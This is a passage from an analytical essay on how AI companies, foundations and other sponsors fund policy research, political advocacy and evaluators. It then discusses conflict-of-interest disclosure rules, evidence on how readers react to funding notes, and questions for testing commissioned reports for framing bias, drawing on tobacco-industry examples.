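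Company lists can also be hard to search, and even accurate ones can be incomplete. Tech Transparency Project (2019), the watchdog behind the earlier list of Google-funded policy papers, put nearly 3,000 Google grants into a searchable database and explained that users could not search Google's own pages by name. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* includes Frank Nagle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among its 23 researchers and identifies him as an advising fellow, but does not mention that he is also, according to Microsoft, the company's chief AI economist.

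### Research inside the companies

Companies also employ their own policy researchers, which gives them all five controls. Anthropic has an institute that studies the effects of AI from inside the company and promises to publish what it finds. Such researchers can see evidence that outsiders can't, including early signs of which jobs customers are automating. But a promise to publish findings may not cover all of them, and outsiders would struggle to notice an omission.

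Employees occasionally object in public. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names. Google said the paper had ignored relevant research. It also said she had resigned, but she said Google had fired her. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI because he thought its economic research was drifting into advocacy.

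Both accounts come from people in dispute with their employer, and a company that reviews drafts will sometimes reject one for poor quality. Gebru's paper came out in 2021, so readers could judge it. It is more worrying when employees quietly agree to drop a paper, or never start one because they know the company would reject it.

### Liability, which the grants leave out

The published topics of these programmes don't include liability for harm caused by machines, the question that occupied the Chamber of Commerce and the trial lawyers, or federal preemption of state AI laws. The public does worry about jobs and taxes, so the companies may have chosen the topics people ask about most. The effect could still resemble that of the tobacco lawyers' choice of research projects. A legislative aide will find plenty of new work on wage insurance for displaced workers and much less on what a chatbot's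 maker owes the family of someone the chatbot harmed.

That gap matters because the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, with Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, as Reporter. The project will produce Principles, which the Institute usually addresses to legislatures and agencies but sometimes to courts, when an area is so new that there is little law to restate. With few cases to summarise, the drafters have to rely more on articles and reports.

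An AI company can't choose the question the American Law Institute studies or its Reporter, but it can pay for articles that the Reporter will read, or send lawyers to talk to the Reporter, as cigarette makers did with William Prosser. The Institute's rule that members set aside their clients' interests covers neither practice.

Some of the analysis comes from bodies that don't sell AI. RAND's *Liability for Harms from AI Systems* (2024) concluded that American tort law already exposes developers to considerable liability, especially those who neglect the industry's best safety practices, although nobody can be sure how courts will apply it. On that account, the main gap is uncertainty about the law, which legislators could reduce without replacing it. The report doesn't fully suit either side, since trial lawyers would like its finding on liability but a company seeking a federal statute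 could cite the uncertainty.

### Political money

Many reports conflate research grants with money meant to influence elections. In the United States, much of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The group supports transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and leaving state laws in place unless Congress passes something stronger. Anthropic says these policies don't serve its commercial interests. Transparency rules would cost it something, but export controls hold back its Chinese rivals, so the policies do partly serve its interests.

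Journalists described the first gift in different ways. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), describes it as money for candidates. Anthropic says both gifts are only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action can't use them to influence an election. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that the group has ties to two super PACs, one for each party, which explains some of the confusion.

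The restriction probably has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic's gift pays for public education, other donors' money can go to campaigns. This argument is stronger here than it was against the Stanford professor on the list of Google papers, because one group is using both kinds of money to promote the same policies. Public First Action had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had supplied less than a quarter of that by then.

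Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have supported it. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026), OpenAI said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that the company itself had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It also criticised astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement.

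In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) listed OpenAI among companies and individuals that had together given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't reveal their donors. This listing and OpenAI's denial could both be true, because the denial covered super PACs, candidates and campaigns but did not mention other non-profits, and OpenAI could have started giving after June. The Center may instead have made a mistake. It campaigns to limit money in politics, so a large total helps its case. The total does not prove that OpenAI itself broke its word.

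### Philanthropic money

Foundations pay for much of the research that urges caution about AI. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows, whose salaries it paid while they worked on technology policy. Some fellows went to the Defense Department and to congressional committees that write AI laws, and others went to think tanks. Coefficient Giving's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

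Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* argues that donors must step in to balance technology companies, because governments lack staff and expertise and the companies can capture them. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended supporting four organisations, including the Institute for Law and AI.

Critics with very different politics similarly object that these donors are too close to the companies. Crozier (2026) raises the objection in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative American newspaper. Ahmed (2026), writing for a British investigative outlet, raises it in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, about United Nations advisers linked to people who had financed the companies the advisers assessed.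 However, a donor's past investment in Anthropic does not make their donations company funding, and neither headline describes a company secretly paying for a report.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticises METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, partly because METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and it works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither fact has much bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate.

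Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published an open letter in 2026 on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The letter asks companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman mapped the forum's funders and staff and found that many members relied on effective altruist funding, and that people moved easily between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs one member organisation, Guidelight, has also been a policy adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at a foundation.

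Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving". Many people would trust such an evaluator less, so the test is fair to apply. He might have put more stress on another interest of the forum's. If companies had to admit outside evaluators, its members would presumably supply some of them, much as trial lawyers would bring the suits that a private right to sue allows.

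His map can't show whether any funder or former colleague changed an evaluation. He used AI heavily to build it and asked readers to report errors, so anyone citing a link should check it. The ties he found look more like selection than control. A foundation that believes AI could cause a catastrophe will fund people who already believe this, and they can then write sincerely and with complete freedom. A legislator who hears mostly from them may come to worry too little about other problems, such as unfair lending decisions or fake images of schoolgirls. Hearing mostly from a company's grantees may skew a legislator's concerns in the opposite direction.

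### The comparison with tobacco

The best-known comparison of technology companies with cigarette makers is *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla published in 2021. They argued that large technology companies used research funding as the tobacco industry had, to look responsible, influence universities, and find friendly academics. They also looked up the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

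Like the list of Google papers, that count measures ties and doesn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. It also covered only professors whose funding the researchers could trace, and those professors may differ from the rest. When more than half of a field has ties, readers can infer little about any one member from a tie.

The comparison with the tobacco industry is partly sound. Both industries have paid for research that bears on their own regulation, and both could steer it by choosing topics. But cigarette companies denied a harm that their own scientists had found, whereas several AI companies often talk about the dangers of their products. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe, and no cigarette maker in the 1960s asked for anything similar. An AI company's interest is therefore harder to identify.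 It might gain from playing down the harm its chatbots do now, and also from playing up a future danger that makes its technology sound powerful.

The tobacco archive contains a reviewer's conclusion before and after Philip Morris executives intervened, but nobody has published similar evidence about a grant from an AI company. This could be because AI companies behave better, or because no court has yet ordered them to open their files.

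### Whether the money changes conclusions

The payments and topics are now fairly well documented, but no study seems to have compared the conclusions of funded and unfunded authors in AI policy research, as one did for reviews of passive smoking. Such a comparison would be useful, although it would not show whether companies had picked sympathetic authors or changed the minds of those they funded.

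The companies already hold the records for a better study of whether their funding affects what researchers write. Microsoft's institute has received more than 800 responses to its calls for proposals, and in at least one round reviewers scored every proposal. If the cutoff for funding were 20 out of 25, researchers who scored 19 and 20 should be very similar in both views and ability, since luck decides much of a one-point difference. If those who scored 20 later wrote more favourably about AI than those who scored 19, the award would be the most likely explanation. Comparing all winners with all losers would not work as well, because agreement with Microsoft's mission raises a proposal's score.

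One round of grants, with about twenty winners, would be far too small a sample, so the study would have to combine several rounds or several companies. Outside readers would also have to judge the papers without knowing who had won. OpenAI could contribute the names of its roughly 400 policy grant applicants, if they agreed, and the scores its reviewers gave them.

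## Disclosure rules and how well they work

Judges and officials who receive a commissioned paper seldom see the emails about it or the sponsor's other commissions. At best they see a note naming the sponsor and must decide how much the funding matters. The US Supreme Court had to decide this in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008).

### Footnote 17

Exxon was appealing against $2.5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. It had helped fund the experiments on mock jurors and had also looked for other scholars. One of its representatives phoned William Freudenburg, a sociology professor, to explore publishing an article against punitive damages in a respectable journal so that Exxon could cite it in its appeal.

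Justice David Souter listed the experiments in footnote 17 of the majority opinion but wrote that the Court declined to rely on them because Exxon had partly funded them. The majority cut the award to about $507 million, largely because it thought punitive damages were too unpredictable, which was also a theme of the experiments. Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor whom Epstein and Clarke quote, still thought the experiments had influenced the justices.

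Most commentators welcomed the refusal. Shireen Barday argued that such research is a problem even when its results are accurate, because it creates an appearance of bias. She found 33 law-review articles on punitive damages that disclosed their funding. Industry had paid for 14 of them, and Exxon alone for 13. Neil Vidmar, who criticised the experiments in detail, also wanted somebody to investigate how Exxon had decided which studies to fund.

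Epstein and Clarke accept that a sponsor's money justifies extra scepticism, but they would not reject a study for that reason alone. They want courts to apply the scientific standards of reliability, validity and transparency. A reliable measurement gives the same answer every time, and a valid one also gives the right answer. A scale that always puts a 300-pound footballer at 75 pounds is reliable but not valid. Transparency means that authors reveal their competing interests. Few judges can check a study's methods themselves, so Epstein and Clarke suggest they look for outward signs, namely published data, peer review and a disclosure policy.

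By those signs the Court chose badly, because it cited with approval a RAND draft marked on its cover as not formally reviewed, and refused to rely on a book from the University of Chicago Press. Epstein and Clarke also point out that companies helped pay for important trials of cholesterol and arthritis drugs, and that patients would be worse off if doctors ignored those trials.

Their argument is weaker on selection. They think sponsors usually fund scholars who already agree with them, and cite a colleague who found it hard to name a scholar whose views a grant had changed. Even if that is true, every study a judge sees could be sound and the collection still lopsided, as with the projects that the tobacco lawyers chose. To correct for this, the judge would need to know how the sponsor chose its projects and whether it had dropped any.

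A complete ban could also leave courts without evidence they need. Epstein and Clarke quote the law professor Richard Hasen, who noted that sometimes no research exists on the factual question at the centre of a case, and that it then makes sense for the litigants to pay for some. Footnote 17 doesn't seem to have produced such a ban. Elwell (2020), in *Industry-Influenced Evidence*, wrote that many courts had failed even to recognise the danger of party-funded science, and proposed that judges require disclosure of industry influence before admitting such research.

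### What authors must disclose

Justice Souter could decline to rely on the experiments because their authors had disclosed Exxon's funding. Many outlets that publish commissioned work do not require authors to say who funded it.

| Where the work appears | What the rules require | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Most American law reviews | Nothing | Any funding |
| American Economic Association journals | Funding for the article, other large payments from interested parties, and any outside right to review it | Who proposed the question |
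| Work by signatories of the 2016 open letter on intellectual property | Funding, relevant consulting and data, by voluntary pledge | Anything, if the author hasn't signed |
| Briefs by outsiders in federal appeals courts | Money meant to pay for the brief, with exceptions | General donations, most members' money, and funding of the studies cited |
| Testimony to the US House of Representatives | Related federal and foreign-government money, and posts in interested organisations | Payments from companies and foundations |
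| Comments to US agencies | Usually nothing | Any funding |
| EU Transparency Register | Lobbying firms' clients, and the largest donors to think tanks and charities | Who paid for a particular paper |
| American think tanks' own reports | Nothing | Donors' names |

Around 2010, Epstein and Clarke asked the twenty leading law reviews whether they had a policy on competing interests, and none did. Epstein and Clarke found this odd in a profession so strict about lawyers' conflicts of interest. Mitchell, in *Empirical Legal Scholarship as Scientific Dialogue*, thought law reviews were unlikely to adopt peer review but could more realistically adopt strict disclosure rules, so that other researchers could check and repeat the work.

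Economists have gone much further. The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* requires authors to name whoever paid for the article and every interested party that has given them $10,000 or more in total over the past three years, even for other work. Access to data counts as support. An interested party is anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake in the subject, so the rule covers foundations as well as companies. In the association's *Disclosure Examples*, an author writing about marginal tax rates has to disclose money from a foundation with a pro-market ideology even though it did not fund the paper, but does not have to disclose their own beliefs.

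The association gives the disclosure statements to referees, so under its rules the need for anonymous review could not have explained the missing funding note in the net neutrality article. If an author hides a payment, the journal can revoke its acceptance of the paper or, after publication, post a notice of the violation. These penalties apply only to the association's own journals. It only urges economists to follow the same principles when they write newspaper articles or testify to legislators.

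In a 2016 open letter, intellectual property scholars made similar promises and also pledged to release the data behind their work. More than 40 colleagues had joined them when UC Law SF published *Professor Feldman Collaborates on Open Letter Urging Ethical Norms in IP Scholarship*.

The House's "truth in testimony" rule was designed mainly to reveal government funding. A professor who testifies must disclose a related federal grant but not a $50,000 fee from a robot maker. The Senate has no equivalent rule for all its committees, so the 2015 dispute over Robert Litan's testimony was more about etiquette than law. Litan, an economist with an unpaid post at Brookings, told a Senate subcommittee that a proposed rule on conflicts of interest among financial advisers would harm savers. He relied on a study he had written with Hal Singer, and his written testimony said that Capital Group, a large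 fund manager, had supported it. He disclosed that the company had paid $85,000 and given feedback on the work only when answering later questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Brookings, and Litan resigned. Brookings attributed his resignation to a separate breach, his use of its name in testimony. His defenders could fairly point out that he had disclosed the funder, which no Senate-wide rule required.

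Agencies that take public comments usually ask for even less disclosure. In 2013 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, encouraged agencies to ask who funded the research they receive. The same year, the workplace safety regulator asked commenters on its silica dust proposal to disclose their financial ties. A group of Republican senators objected that the request could discourage comments.

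The EU's register applies to organisations that lobby its institutions, and commissioning a policy paper counts as lobbying. A consultancy or law firm that lobbies must list its clients. Think tanks and charities must name any donor that gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget. A think tank with a budget of €5 million could therefore take €500,000 from one company without naming it, and a reader might not be able to learn from the register who paid for a particular report.

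### Friend-of-the-court briefs

People and groups that are not parties to a case can file an amicus, or friend-of-the-court, brief. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae* (2026) reproduces the rule that governs these briefs in federal appeals courts. Except for the federal government and the states, anyone who files must state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and whether a party or its lawyer gave money intended to pay for it. They must also name anyone else who gave money for that purpose, other than the filer, its members and its lawyers.

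Most of the ways to avoid disclosing who funded a friend-of-the-court brief come from two phrases in the rule. The rule covers only money *intended* for the brief, so a chatbot maker fighting a lawsuit could give a non-profit $2 million a year for general purposes, and the non-profit could file a brief on its side without mentioning the gift. The rule also exempts members of the group filing the brief, so a second chatbot maker worried about the same precedent could join a trade association, pay for its entire brief and remain anonymous.

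Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Hank Johnson wanted stricter disclosure rules. In a comment letter quoted in Jacobin's *Supreme Court Lobbyists Don't Want to Reveal Their Funders* (2025), they warned that rich donors can secretly pay for dozens of seemingly separate briefs and for the studies those briefs cite. No version of Rule 29 has required disclosure of who funded those studies.

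The committee that drafts the appellate rules published a stronger version in August 2024, which would have required groups to disclose when a party had supplied at least 25% of their revenue. The text in the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) does not include that requirement. The committee had received more than 400 comment letters, and according to *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025), plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers joined in opposing the plan. The two sides disagree on almost everything else in tort law, but both file many briefs and have contributors who prefer privacy.

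The surviving version of the proposed amicus disclosure rule still required groups to name people who had joined within the past year and given over $100 for the brief. The judiciary's governing body approved it in September 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Dever and Eid (2026) withdrew it in March, in *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*, because of concerns that naming new members would invade their privacy and discourage contributions. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) records that the committee then voted 5–1 to delete that requirement. The committee above it approved the rest unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). The Supreme Court must still adopt the change, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before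 December 2027. The existing rule applies until then.

The revised rule would require somewhat more disclosure about parties. A group would have to disclose that a party owns or controls most of it, and a party that knew a group had hidden the party's help would have to tell the court. A group less than a year old would have to give the date of its creation, which might expose one set up for a particular lawsuit. The revised rule is weaker than the current one in that gifts of $100 or less would no longer have to be disclosed.

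Smith and Lucas (2025), in *It's a Trap! A (Likely Unconstitutional) Solution in Search of a Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argue that judges should decide cases on the merits, regardless of anyone's identity. This is close to Epstein and Clarke's view of research, but it applies poorly to briefs. Rule 29 already requires each group to state its identity and interest in the case, and that statement can mislead a judge if somebody else paid for the brief. The privacy objection is stronger. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had good reason to fear reprisals, to hand over its membership list. A rule strict enough to expose every company behind a trade association's brief could also expose people at similar risk, unless it treated corporate and individual donors differently.

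### How often authors disclose

Few people have checked how many authors comply. Epstein and Clarke read the opening footnotes of 499 articles from 2008, 343 in the law reviews of 25 leading schools and 156 in six refereed journals. In about 26% of the articles, authors thanked at least one funder, usually a university or a government agency. Authors disclosed money from industry or foundations in 12% of the refereed articles and 5% of the law review articles.

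In their 2013 essay *Disclosure, Scholarly Ethics, and the Future of Law Reviews*, Ronald Collins and Lisa Lerman cite a much lower overall figure, with only 5.5% of law-review articles in 2008 acknowledging any financial support, perhaps half of it from universities. The figures probably differ partly because Epstein and Clarke looked at prestigious schools, whose professors get more research money, and included refereed journals.

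Neither figure measures compliance, because an article without a funding note may have a hidden sponsor or no sponsor at all. Most law professors need little more than a salary and a library to do their research. Finding out how many authors hide payments requires a separate list of payments. The count of Google-funded papers, despite its faults, comes closer to an audit because it started from Google's own lists of award winners. It found that many directly funded papers did not acknowledge the money. The search for undeclared Coca-Cola researchers worked in the other direction and showed that a company's published list can also be incomplete.

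Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, read the disclosures for every article published in two economics journals from 2019 to 2023. They classed 39% of the papers in the *American Economic Review* and 29% of those in the *RAND Journal of Economics* as potentially conflicted. Their definition is broad, and one of the most common conflicts was reliance on data that an outside body could withhold. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the 5% for law reviews, but they suggest how much a reader may miss when a journal doesn't ask for disclosures.

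Only 2% of the economists who answered Barrios and colleagues' survey thought their profession disclosed its conflicts of interest properly. Recipients knew the survey was about conflicts of interest, and about one in ten replied, so economists who were already annoyed about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

Audits of think tanks usually examine the whole organisation, but even a full list of donors would not tell a reader which donor paid for which report. In 2025 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less military foreign policy, reviewed 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks and found that more than a third revealed nothing about their donors. Quincy competes with many of them for attention, but anyone can check its finding on their websites.

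### What readers do with a funding note

Disclosure is meant to make readers more careful. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which it also changed how advisers behaved. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a written suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

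| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| High estimate, kept secret | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

When the conflict of interest was disclosed, advisers raised their suggestions by about $4. Estimators became more sceptical and guessed about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. That was too little to cancel the extra exaggeration, so on average they guessed worse than people who had no warning. Cain and colleagues think advisers exaggerated partly because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and partly because they felt that giving a warning entitled them to be less scrupulous.

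The advisers in the original experiment were estimating the value of coins, which is very different from writing about preemption, and they faced no penalty for exaggerating. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, and that some researchers expect feedback, sanctions and professional norms to prevent disclosure from doing harm. They reply that disclosure tends to succeed only in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the original experiment, so he isn't neutral, but commissioned authors do seem to be sincere more often than not. Readers who have been warned to expect a liar will probably become less wary when an author plainly believes the argument.

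Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research on laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both branded and generic. The federal law hardly changed the average payment, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors. In states with public lists, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Publicity may therefore deter people with only a slight interest and leave sponsors with those who don't mind being listed.

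Readers can also discount industry-funded work too much. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American internists summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary listed funding from a drug company, funding from the federal National Institutes of Health, or no funding source. The doctors recognised differences in rigour, but at every level of rigour they rated the company-funded trials lower.

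Barrios and colleagues summarise the result as doctors being half as willing to prescribe a drug from an industry trial as one from an NIH trial. The "half" is an odds ratio of about 0.52, so if 50% of doctors would prescribe after an NIH trial, about 34% would after an industry one. That is still a large difference for a rigorous trial, in which the sponsor has limited room to influence the result.

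Barrios and colleagues combined medical reviews from 1998 to 2023 that compared sponsored and unsponsored studies. Sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely to report a significant result in the sponsor's favour. For observational studies, which don't assign treatments at random, the odds were 22 times as high, while for randomised trials the difference was much smaller. Readers therefore have reason to discount sponsored randomised trials a little and sponsored studies with looser methods a lot. Sponsored legal analysis probably warrants the larger discount.

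Barrios and colleagues gave short descriptions of economics research findings to economists and to 1,500 members of the American public. Each person rated how much they believed a finding, then read a randomly chosen disclosure about its author and reported how it changed their trust. On average, a conflict reduced trust by 28%. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced it by 37% and one of $1 million by 44%, so readers cared much more about whether there was a payment than about its size.

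Economists tended to be more lenient about conflicts of interest in their own specialism. When a paper on a trading strategy was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among competition specialists. Competition specialists were the more lenient group when an expert witness wrote a paper about supermarket mergers. Specialists may understand the conflicts in their own field better, but the two groups can't both be right to be lenient about their own field and strict about the other's. Tort scholars may be similarly lenient when they judge other tort scholars' consulting.

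These percentages depend on Barrios and colleagues' choice to count "seriously" reduced trust as a 50% fall and "somewhat" reduced trust as a 20% fall. Asking people directly how a disclosure changes their mind also suggests to them that it should. In January 2026 they added a better test to their registered plan, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (2023). They planned to recruit 20,878 people, show each a single finding, and compare those who saw a disclosure with those who didn't.

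Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. A legislator can learn from a funding note alone that a report may be biased, but not by how much. Comparing the report with one by an author who has less stake in the issue gives some idea of the size of the bias.

### Disclosing who had control

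Readers can use a note that names the payer to answer only the last of the five questions about independence that apply to any commissioned study. "Supported by Capital Group" could describe a grant with no further involvement from the company, or a paper that its staff edited line by line. Readers who can't tell which happened will probably treat both papers alike, which favors sponsors who control the work over those who leave it alone.

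Readers respond strongly when a disclosure note describes the sponsor's control over the research. Barrios and colleagues found that trust fell by 52% if readers learned that a company had supplied the data and kept a right to review the results, but rose by 12% if they learned that it had given up that right. Chicago Booth Review's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* (2025) presents this as an argument for both fewer conflicts and more disclosure. Unlike a rule that requires only the sponsor's name, disclosing control also gives sponsors a practical reason to give it up, because readers will find the paper more persuasive.

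The American Economic Association's rule on outside rights of review is the only one in the table that directly covers a sponsor's power over the text, apart from Rule 29's narrow requirement to disclose who wrote a brief. None of the rules requires authors to disclose who thought of the question or how the sponsor found them.

A full disclosure note on a white paper about robots might contain the following. An association of robot makers paid a law firm $60,000, half of it on delivery. The association proposed the question and approached two other firms before this one. The firm has defended three of the association's members in court. The association's staff read two drafts and asked for nine changes, and the lawyers made six, including the removal of a section on strict liability. The association could have stopped publication. It also commissioned a separate memo on the same subject,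 which it has not released.

That disclosure takes under a hundred words and gives a reader much more information than the association's name on the cover. The reader would look up strict liability elsewhere and ask to see the second memo. Reassuring answers would also be informative.

A disclosure note can be long without being useful. Epstein and Clarke reprint one from a trial of an arthritis drug, in which a single researcher reports consulting fees from nine companies and the rest of the team's disclosures fill most of a page. The list doesn't show who had the final say over the paper. Epstein and Clarke want authors to disclose affiliations as well as money. They cite a study of the Second Amendment right to bear arms that the Supreme Court used in another 2008 case. One of the study's authors sat on the board of the National Rifle Association, the main American gun-rights group. For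 borderline cases, they like the journal *Nature*'s test, under which authors should declare any financial interest that would embarrass them if it came out later.

Sponsors would resist fuller disclosure notes, and lawyers would need their clients' permission to describe what the clients had asked for. Authors could also describe the terms too favorably. Alan Krueger told readers that his contract with Uber gave him full discretion over the text, but they had to take his word for it. Journals and think tanks could ask authors to publish the contract itself, with the fee redacted if necessary. The contract would show who could approve or block the paper, but not informal influence such as a friendly phone call about the next commission.

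## How to test a commissioned report for framing bias

Few authors publish their contracts, so readers usually have to judge a commissioned report from its text, its notes and what they can find online. Eight questions can help, whoever the sponsor is. Many of the clearest examples come from the British debate over plain (or "standardised") cigarette packaging. When the Department of Health consulted the public in 2012, the four largest tobacco companies in Britain sent it 1,521 pages arguing against the policy. Researchers at the University of Bath later checked parts of these submissions against their sources.

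### The question and the comparison

A reader can test for framing bias by checking who chose the report's question and which questions are missing. A sponsor who picks the question can get a favorable answer even from an honest author. According to Bero, three tobacco companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research, which in the 1990s funded dozens of projects suggesting that indoor pollutants such as carpet fumes and dirty air filters were more harmful than tobacco smoke. To find missing questions, a reader can list what someone with the opposite interest would want to know before reading the report, then look for each item. For a manufacturer's paper on robot injuries, the list might include how many injured people now get any compensation, and for a trial lawyers' paper, how many claims are weak.

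Every author leaves something out, so an omission alone does not show why the author made it. It is more telling if the sponsor probably had the missing information. Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, found that when the Department of Health asked for any further evidence about packaging, none of the four tobacco companies cited the industry's internal research on it, although files released in lawsuits describe studies of how a pack's style affects the taste smokers perceive. The companies may have shared such research with officials in confidence.

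A reader can test a report for framing bias by checking what the author compares each risk with. If the author compares totals, as the Chamber of Commerce's lawyers did with robot deaths and all workplace deaths, the reader should ask for both figures as rates, such as deaths per million hours of work near the machine. The rates can show that an impression of safety or danger came from the comparison, but the corrected risk may still be as small as the totals suggested.

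### The notes and the sources

A reader can check whether the sources cited in a report's notes support its text. Few readers do, so an author can misquote a source at little risk. Before the consultation, the Department had commissioned a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question by fixed rules. Japan Tobacco International (JTI) quoted it as finding that the "overall pattern of findings is mixed". The rest of the sentence said that the findings tended to support a deterrent effect on smoking.

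Checking everything is slow. One full-time researcher on Ulucanlar's team took 26 working days to analyse 105 pages. A reader with an afternoon could instead pick twenty notes at random and read the passage around each quotation. If 14% of all the notes were misleading, the chance of finding none among the twenty would be about 5% (0.86^20). So if all twenty are sound, it is unlikely that more than about one in seven of all the notes is misleading. The reader should also check every note on which the main conclusion depends. A misquotation is the firmest result any of these questions can produce, because the sponsor can't easily dispute it, but it doesn't prove that the author meant to mislead or that the conclusion is wrong.

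Do the cited sources share a sponsor? Ten sources that agree are much less convincing if one company paid for them all. *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) gives the example of British American Tobacco (BAT), which quoted a warning from the Tobacco Retailers Alliance, "a coalition of 26 000 independent shopkeepers". The Tobacco Manufacturers' Association funds the alliance, and BAT is one of the three companies that fund the association.

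To find such links, Evans-Reeves and colleagues looked for a funding statement in the company's submission and then in the cited document, and finally searched online for ties between the document's author and the industry. These steps give a count of a report's independent sources, though a source with ties may still be correct.

### Double standards

One test is whether the author applies the same rule to widening liability as to narrowing it, because a preference about who should pay can look like a principle about how law should change. Both the Chamber's lawyers and the trial lawyers wanted courts to apply existing law for now, but the Chamber's lawyers were more willing to accept narrower liability later, and the trial lawyers wider liability. An author who treats the two kinds of change differently has some reason beyond the stated principle. That reason may be a good one, since someone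 could sincerely believe that losing a useful technology is worse than leaving some injuries uncompensated.

A report may show framing bias if it calls future harms "speculative" but not lost innovation, since both are predictions that need evidence. British American Tobacco (BAT) quoted a 2008 government document that described research on plain packs as "speculative" because it relied on asking people what they might do. Yet BAT also suggested that plain packs might tempt young people as a "forbidden fruit", citing one study whose authors had warned that it was hard to generalise from. An author writing about household robots could do the same by dismissing future injuries as conjecture while treating the inventions that lawsuits might prevent as a known loss. Listing each prediction in a report with the evidence offered for it can reveal unequal standards of proof, but not which standard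 is right. The fair correction may be to doubt both predictions.

One test is whether the argument would survive if the sponsor had the opposite interest. JTI's expert Timothy Devinney wrote that the ideal study would randomly assign whole cities to have plain packs or not, over a long period. This is unworkable, since people travel between cities. More generally, the companies and their experts wanted governments to wait for evidence of how real smokers behaved, which could come only after a government had acted. The companies would hardly have accepted that condition for a new policy they wanted themselves, such as a tax cut to discourage smuggling. By contrast, the trial lawyers' point that people are slow to take back control of a car would be just as good if a car maker had made it. An argument that fails this test is a poor reason for its conclusion, though the conclusion may have better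 support.

### Forecasts

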